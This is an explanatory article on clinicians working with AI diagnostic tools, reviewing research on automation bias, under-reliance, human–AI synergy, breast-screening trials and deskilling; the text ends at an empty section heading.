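It is hard to tell in advance who will benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted the AI's effect. Daniel Martin, in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a new experiment on AI recommendations and re-analyses the radiologists' data, again finding that people gave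 the AI too little weight.

Under-reliance may fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year, which suggests that they gave the tool more weight as they got used to it. The drop doesn't show that they had learned to allow for overlapping evidence, and giving the tool more weight without doing so could increase double counting.

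### Can a clinician do this at the bedside?

A clinician can rarely combine the percentage with other evidence precisely. The specialist's likelihood ratios of 3 and 2 are invented, and a real specialist would seldom know the actual values. Researchers have measured ratios for many tests, but a tool's maker is unlikely to publish how much its score adds to what a particular doctor has already considered. Morgan and colleagues note that even the probability of disease before testing is hard to look up for many conditions, and one of their participants objected that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

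The method also simplifies the choice by assuming that the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and that the doctor either acts or doesn't. The lung specialist could instead repeat the scan in three months, which might be the best option for a patient close to the threshold.

Rough arithmetic is often enough, however. If the man's risk before the AI result were 2%, even multiplying the odds by the full 6 would raise it to only 11%, below the 20% threshold, so double counting would not change the decision. Precision matters more near the threshold. If the specialist thinks the tool's new information is worth a ratio between 2 and 3, the man's risk is between 18% and 25%, so the score cannot settle whether he should have the biopsy, and the decision may depend on his own view of the risks.

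Most of the benefit comes from knowing what the percentage is based on. Before using a score, a clinician should ask:

1. **Which patients did the developers study?** A TumorSight Risk score, for example, is no guide for a woman whose type of breast cancer falls outside the software's intended use.
2. **Which inputs does the score use?** The clinician should not count these facts again. She should also check that they are correct, since a non-smoker recorded as a smoker will get the wrong percentage.
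3. **Which outcome does it predict, and over what period?** A 10% risk of any recurrence within five years is very different from a 10% risk of distant metastasis within ten.
4. **Has anyone checked the percentages locally?** If only 20 of every 100 patients given 40% at her hospital have cancer, she should start from 20%.
5. **What do I know about this patient that the model doesn't?** The old scan is a good example. A smoker's cough is a weaker one, because many heavy smokers cough whether or not they have cancer, and the model has already taken the smoking into account.

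## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Published figures for how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice range from 0.2% to about 80%, largely because researchers count different things. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give AI too little weight on average, but radiologists can still follow it in some of the cases where it is wrong.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission if she acts on wrong advice, for example by calling back a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot. She makes an error of omission if she misses a cancer because the software didn't flag it. The two overlap when a doctor accepts a "benign" result for a melanoma, because she both follows wrong advice and misses a cancer.

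### How researchers count the errors

Suppose software marks 70 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone would find 20 of the 30 it leaves unmarked. If she finds only 15 of those 30 when she uses the software, she has made five errors of omission because of it. Researchers who looked only at her aided readings would see 15 missed cancers and couldn't tell that she would have missed ten of them anyway. To count the errors caused by the software, they need a no-AI arm, in which the same or similar clinicians read without the tool.

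Errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, are hard to study because a good tool makes few mistakes. A doctor who reads 50 cases with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time will see about one error. Researchers therefore often give wrong advice deliberately in cases they have chosen.

Researchers can also ask clinicians for an answer before and after they see the advice, and count the switches from right to wrong. A switch is good evidence that the advice changed someone's mind. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the advice than one who sees it first, so the count may underestimate how often doctors follow wrong advice from tools that show their output from the start.

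### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The longest record of clinicians working with fallible software comes from mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection* reports an early laboratory test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. With CAD, they identified cancer in 42.1% of readings of women who had it, up from 32.2%. They also recalled healthy women more often, in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

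*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how quickly computer-aided detection (CAD) software spread. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2001 US radiologists used it on less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and it cost over $400 million a year.

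Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which began using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, in Contemporary OB/GYN, reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Fenton told Health Imaging, in *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, that it was unfortunate the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits.

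The extra false alarms look like errors of commission, and Lehman and colleagues also found signs of errors of omission. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about four fifths of them read with CAD. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software, and their specificity was almost identical. But among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

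Sensitivity may have dropped with CAD because radiologists took unmarked areas to be safe. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if the software had not marked them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites another, in which incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found without help. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the drop in sensitivity because it comes from a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD.

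The marks were also very hard to use well. On the most optimistic view, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false marks may easily dismiss the correct one too.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. This comparison is useful for a country that pays for two readers, but it can't show whether CAD makes a single reader better. In 2015 Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering CAD, in a commentary that The Hospitalist adapted as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

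Other fields had overlooked similar problems. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed earlier research and found that decision support mostly improved overall performance, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) still described the effect of inaccurate output on clinicians as relatively unexplored.

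### Trials since 2025

The best recent evidence on a model's own errors comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. Of the 5,264 aided readings, 477 were right where the same pathologist had been wrong without the model. Another 32 were wrong where the pathologist had been right without it, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the model's error.

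How large those 12 seem depends on the total:

| Readings included | Number | Share in which the pathologist gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| All aided readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Model was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| Model was wrong and the pathologist may have been right alone | At most 39 | At least 31% |

In 93 of the 120 readings, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the model's error, but in 81 of those 93 she had also been wrong without the model. Subtracting these 81 from the 120 leaves the 39 readings in which the model's advice could have changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

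All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.2% is the relevant figure for a hospital manager who wants to know how much harm to expect. For a pathologist who wonders whether she would stand by a correct diagnosis when the software contradicts it, the 31% is more relevant, although it rests on only 12 events. Some switches would have happened without AI, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In the other 20 readings that went from right to wrong, the pathologist had not adopted an error by the model.

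The balance was much worse in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 aided assessments, experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so 7% of aided assessments went from right to wrong. The lung pathologists' figure on the same basis was 0.2%, or 0.6% counting every right answer they abandoned.

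Researchers studying how clinicians respond to wrong advice from language models have mostly inserted the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

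Physicians who received error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three cases. If the errors affected accuracy only in those three cases, accuracy in them was about 62%.

Part of that gap of 29 percentage points reflects missing correct advice, not physicians being misled by bad advice. Physicians in the error-free group had correct answers available for all six cases, while the others had them for only three. The trial had no arm without AI, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect physicians from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1, physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher when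 the researchers added cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be.

### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

The figure of about 80% comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the standard BI-RADS scale, where 1 is negative and 5 is highly suspicious. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

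| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with those for mammograms that had correct suggestions, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been wrong without the AI. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Rating a mammogram 2 instead of 1 counts as an error, but both categories mean that nothing suspicious is there.

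Doctors may defer to any adviser, whether human or AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant saw eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

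The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. But labeling the advice as AI made no significant difference to how accurately they or the other doctors diagnosed the patients. Doctors' stated opinions of AI are therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. Among radiologists, 28% were susceptible and another 28% got both cases right. Among the other doctors, 42% were susceptible and 17% got both right. It follows that radiologists were wrong in about half of the cases with bad advice, and the other doctors in about 62%.

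Two cases are too few to show whether some radiologists are consistently more critical of AI advice than others. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of error in each case, 25% would have got both wrong and 25% both right by luck alone, which is close to what happened.

### Does an explanation expose a biased model?

The errors that researchers plant in AI advice are usually unrelated to each other, but a real model may repeat the same error for the same kind of patient. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the example of a model that could learn to underdiagnose heart disease in women because it was trained on records in which doctors had done so.

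*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants responded to systematically biased AI models. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, three of them with a biased model.

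Without AI, 73% of clinicians' diagnoses were correct. Healthcare Dive reports that a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and a biased one lowered it by 11.3, to about 62%. Because the drop is measured against accuracy without AI, it can't be due merely to a lack of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

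About half the participants also saw a heatmap with each prediction, showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, these explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could have been chance. This is where explanations should help most if they let clinicians check a model's reasoning. The effect may have been small because a heatmap shows which areas influenced the model but not why they support the diagnosis. For example, a bright patch over the lungs looks sensible whether or not the model is right about pneumonia.

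*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmap-like explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Other kinds of explanation might do better, particularly if they let a doctor check a fact instead of showing which parts of the scan influenced the model.

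### What makes clinicians more likely to follow an error?

Experience with the task seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice, as it did in the mammography experiment. But Gaube and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, drawing on Goddard's review, explains that clinicians who are confident in their own decisions rely less on technology, but growing familiarity with a system can lead them to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

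Errors are also harder to catch when checking takes work. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, doctors could have recognised some of the wrong advice by adjusting the contrast of the X-ray or magnifying part of it. Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease was in places radiologists often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

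*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* discusses people who followed the software's advice even after opening the information that showed it was wrong, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts adopted errors at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure. Their estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried, but there were only 38 adopted errors in total, so the researchers could do no more than describe this pattern. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift, and this tendency to miss errors is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal.

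A doctor who has seen a tool be right hundreds of times has less reason to check it, so she may miss a higher share of its errors than she would with a less accurate tool. For this reason, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate software will not solve the problem by itself. Greater accuracy may still reduce the number of wrong decisions, because there are fewer errors to follow.

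### Do these rates apply to real patients?

The most serious objection to the experiments is that their tools were wrong far too often. The advice was wrong in 25% of cases in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 30% in the one by Dratsch and colleagues, and half of the AI-assisted cases in the one by Jabbour and colleagues. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses left out the correct one for 8 of 16 patients. The lung pathology model was wrong in 2.3% of aided readings.

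To predict harm in practice, we need to multiply how often a tool is wrong by how often clinicians follow its errors. If a tool is wrong in 30% of cases and clinicians follow half of its errors, they make 150 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. If a better tool is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians trust it so much that they follow 80% of its errors, they make 16 wrong decisions per 1,000. Patients are much safer with the better tool, even though clinicians follow a larger share of its errors.

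Nobody knows whether frequent errors in an experiment make participants more or less likely to follow each one. Participants who notice several bad suggestions may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how often a trusting doctor would follow a rare error. But researchers may also choose errors that are more plausible than a real tool's, which would make participants follow them more often.

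The other difference is that no patient is harmed when a participant gets a written case wrong. Participants may therefore take less care than they would with a patient, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have reviewed cases less carefully online. Participants also have nobody to examine, like the doctors in the DermaSensor studies.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians also follow wrong computer advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The acceptance rate is well below the rates in most of the planted-error experiments, but still too high to dismiss.

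A recent trial in working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. That conclusion is too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also covers the notes as a whole, so it could miss a few cases in which a doctor copied a serious error.

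### When is it reasonable to follow a tool that is sometimes wrong?

Suppose a doctor answers a yes/no question correctly for 800 of 1,000 patients, and a tool does so for 900. If their errors are independent, the results look like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

Suppose a doctor is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and an AI tool is right about 900. They disagree about 260 patients, and the tool is right about 180 of them. If the doctor can't tell when the tool is right, she should follow it every time. She will then be right about 900 patients instead of 800, but she will also switch from a right answer to a wrong one 80 times. A study that counted such switches would report an automation bias rate of 8%. *Stuck on Suggestions* reported a slightly lower rate, 7%, but in that study following the AI left experts worse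 off.

Right-to-wrong switches therefore mean little unless they are compared with the number of errors the tool corrected. The lung pathologists gained 477 correct diagnoses and lost 32, a ratio of about 15 to 1, so relying on the model was sensible unless a lost diagnosis did far more harm than a gained one did good. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, clinicians would be more accurate without AI if its predictions were biased for more than about one patient in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

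Some of the radiologists' errors in the mammography experiment came from trust that the researchers had deliberately built up by starting with ten correct suggestions in a row. A radiologist who began with no idea how accurate the system was, and recognised all ten as correct, could reasonably have put the chance that the next would be right at about 92% (by a standard formula, 11 ÷ 12). The true figure was 70%.

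Following a tool becomes a bias when a clinician ignores signs that it is wrong in a particular case. Gaube and colleagues found such signs, since doctors rated the wrong advice as worse on average and were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Many of them seem to have had doubts that didn't change their decisions.

An experiment could test directly whether doctors still check a tool's advice by making some of its errors obvious and others subtle. A doctor who relies on the tool for good reasons will still catch most of the obvious errors, such as a report on the wrong lung. If she catches no more of these than of the subtle ones, she has probably stopped checking.

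Adjunctive use also depends on the doctor's own examination. If the doctor in the example follows the tool in all 260 disagreements, her patients do as well as they would with the tool alone. If she recognises half of the 80 cases in which she is right and the tool is wrong, and still accepts all 180 of the tool's corrections, she will judge 940 patients correctly.

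## Do clinicians with AI do better than either alone?

A doctor who can often tell when a tool is wrong will make better decisions with it than the tool would alone. The adjunctive limit assumes that clinicians have this ability, but regulators seldom ask for proof. Even the FDA's 2026 order on skin-lesion devices, which requires doctors to be more accurate with the device than without it, doesn't require them to be more accurate than the device alone. A device could therefore pass even if patients would do better with doctors who always followed it.

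### The average result of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The paper uses "augmentation" to mean that people did better with AI than without it, and "synergy" to mean that they also did better than the AI alone.

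The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The average *g*, which includes a small correction for sample size, was 0.64 for augmentation, a medium to large gain. For synergy it was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the combination did a little worse than the better of the two alone.

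The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
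|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation is consistent with this. If each task is a yes/no question, people's errors are independent of the AI's, and people reconsider only when the AI disagrees with them, they would have settled about 86% of the disagreements about birds correctly, but only about 60% of those about hotel reviews. The AI would have been right in about 69% of the disagreements about reviews, so people would have done better to accept its answer every time.

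These averages come from varied experiments, many of which tested students or paid online workers instead of clinicians, and few used anything like today's language models. The type of task also mattered. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but may have done better when writing or designing something (*g* = 0.19, which could be chance). Reading an X-ray for pneumonia is the first type of task, while writing a treatment plan is closer to the second.

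The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers reporting these experiments and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Average synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When participants were given explanations of the AI's output, there was a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a probable gain with it (0.3).

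None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those 10 papers could explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, clinicians will learn more easily when to overrule a diagnostic tool than a prognostic one, because prognostic forecasts take years to check.

### Doctors and language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group each doctor was in.

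The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison favoured the model in two ways. The researchers had refined the model's prompt over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Clinicians had also picked out and summarised the facts of each case beforehand, which is a large part of a doctor's work with a real patient. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight.

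A second trial suggested that how doctors used the model had been part of the problem. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors the same six cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers showed each doctor how to paste in the full case. One group could see the model's analysis before answering. The other answered first, and the model then set out where it agreed and disagreed with them.

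| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the model alone.) This time, doctors clearly benefited from the model but still did not outperform it. The comparison included only 30 of the model's own answers, too few to show whether the doctors had matched it.

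The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctor-first group, so some of that group's improvement might have come from looking at the case again. The model's second opinion was also not fully independent. It was told to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. Its agreement with a doctor is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from an independent second opinion.

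The model-first group also scored about 9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This result is useful for a model this accurate, but the trial didn't test what happens when the model is badly wrong, which is when doctors most need their own opinion.

The revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from April 2026 that used a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The researchers based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They asked 101 experienced generalists to write plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. An automated grader compared each plan with a list of possible actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm.

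Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but they scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model, because the doctors and the model made different mistakes.

The scoring probably exaggerates the doctors' shortfall because it rewards complete plans. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader often marked implied actions as missing, so a doctor who doesn't write "come back if it gets worse" because she says it to everyone would lose points. Applying an AI system's recommendations without review could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, mostly because the recommendations left out something important.

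People who know less about a subject may gain far more from AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

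### Good advice that clinicians don't use

Doctors who leave out a model's good recommendations show under-reliance, meaning they give correct output less weight than its accuracy warrants. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also gave an AI's percentages too little weight.

A trial with real patients found the same tendency. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in Kenya. Half had a language model built into the patient record. It checked their notes during the consultation and showed a red alert if the recorded care looked wrong or harmful.

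Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely sound in 918. The officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since only 82 alerts fell short of that rating, the officers followed none of the advice in at least 150 cases where the experts had judged it sound.

The experts considered 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified, but in at least 484 of those, the officers followed the model's advice in part or in full. The total therefore overstates how often officers dismissed the advice. The experts seem to have faulted many officers for following only part of it.

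Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Officers with the model did write better notes and treatment plans.

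Patients might have benefited more if officers had followed more of the alerts. The trial can't show this, because no group had to follow them and most patients in primary care recover anyway. Pressing clinicians to comply is also risky, because the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and an officer who had learned to accept every alert would have accepted those too.

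### Can a hospital predict who will benefit?

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist would gain or lose from AI assistance. A hospital therefore could not rely on these traits to give AI only to the radiologists it helps.

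Some of the radiologists with the lowest unaided scores will have scored badly by chance, and they would do better the next time with or without AI. A hospital that tested radiologists once, gave AI to the bottom half and tested them again could easily credit the software with an improvement that was due only to chance.

An average can also hide these differences. If half of a hospital's radiologists gain five percentage points with a tool and the other half lose five, the average doesn't change, although the second group's patients are worse off. Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who worked on the study, made this point in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026), and warned that giving AI to everyone creates "winners and losers". Sorting radiologists by seniority doesn't seem to help with newer imaging either. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists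 in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists.

### Screening programmes that changed the workflow

The most encouraging results come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

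The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers, those found after a clear screening result and before the next round. A programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, so fewer interval cancers would be better evidence that it was catching dangerous ones.

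HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. According to epocrates, screening with AI also found a larger share of cancers than the 73.8% found by standard reading, had the same specificity (98.5%), and gave radiologists less to read.

ecancer described the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers had set out to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse than double reading, and it passed that test.

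The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, so it is strong evidence about the arrangement as a whole. It can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone.

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), was much larger, with 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled a slightly smaller share of women. Among the women recalled, 17.9% of those screened with AI had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those screened without it.

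These figures come from ordinary practice, where radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they used it more often for women who were more likely to have cancer, the detection rate would have been higher with AI even if the software had not helped. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that the AI caused the improvement, but stronger evidence that radiologists can use it on a large scale without recalling more women.

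*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared AI alone with a radiologist alone by running Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers that emerged over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%). When the researchers simulated replacing the second radiologist with the software, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. No radiologist saw the AI's output in this part of the study, so it didn't test how the remaining radiologist would respond to that output.

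AI can also check mammograms after radiologists have read them. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that flagged mammograms for another review after the usual double reading. The AI could not influence the first two radiologists because they had already given their opinions, but each flag meant extra work for a third.

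### Does routine use of AI weaken a clinician's own skill?

The safety of an adjunct depends on the clinician's own judgement, which might weaken if the clinician relies on software every day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

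HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided examinations before they had worked with AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that the study was observational, a limit the researchers stressed, according to Scimex. Once AI was available, nobody randomly assigned patients to have a colonoscopy with or without it. If doctors tended to use AI for patients they were more worried about, the unaided group would have had fewer adenomas to find. The endoscopists' workload could also have changed over the same period.

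Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have become used to the software pointing out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be easier to reverse, but just as bad for patients until then. There is also evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls Okumura and colleagues' study of similar software "a reassuring signal".

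A trial could settle whether using AI weakens endoscopists' unaided skill by randomly assigning them to work with or without it for a year and then testing all of them without it. Until someone runs one, a cautious hospital could have its doctors do some examinations unaided and track how many adenomas they find.

### Should AI and clinicians divide the cases?

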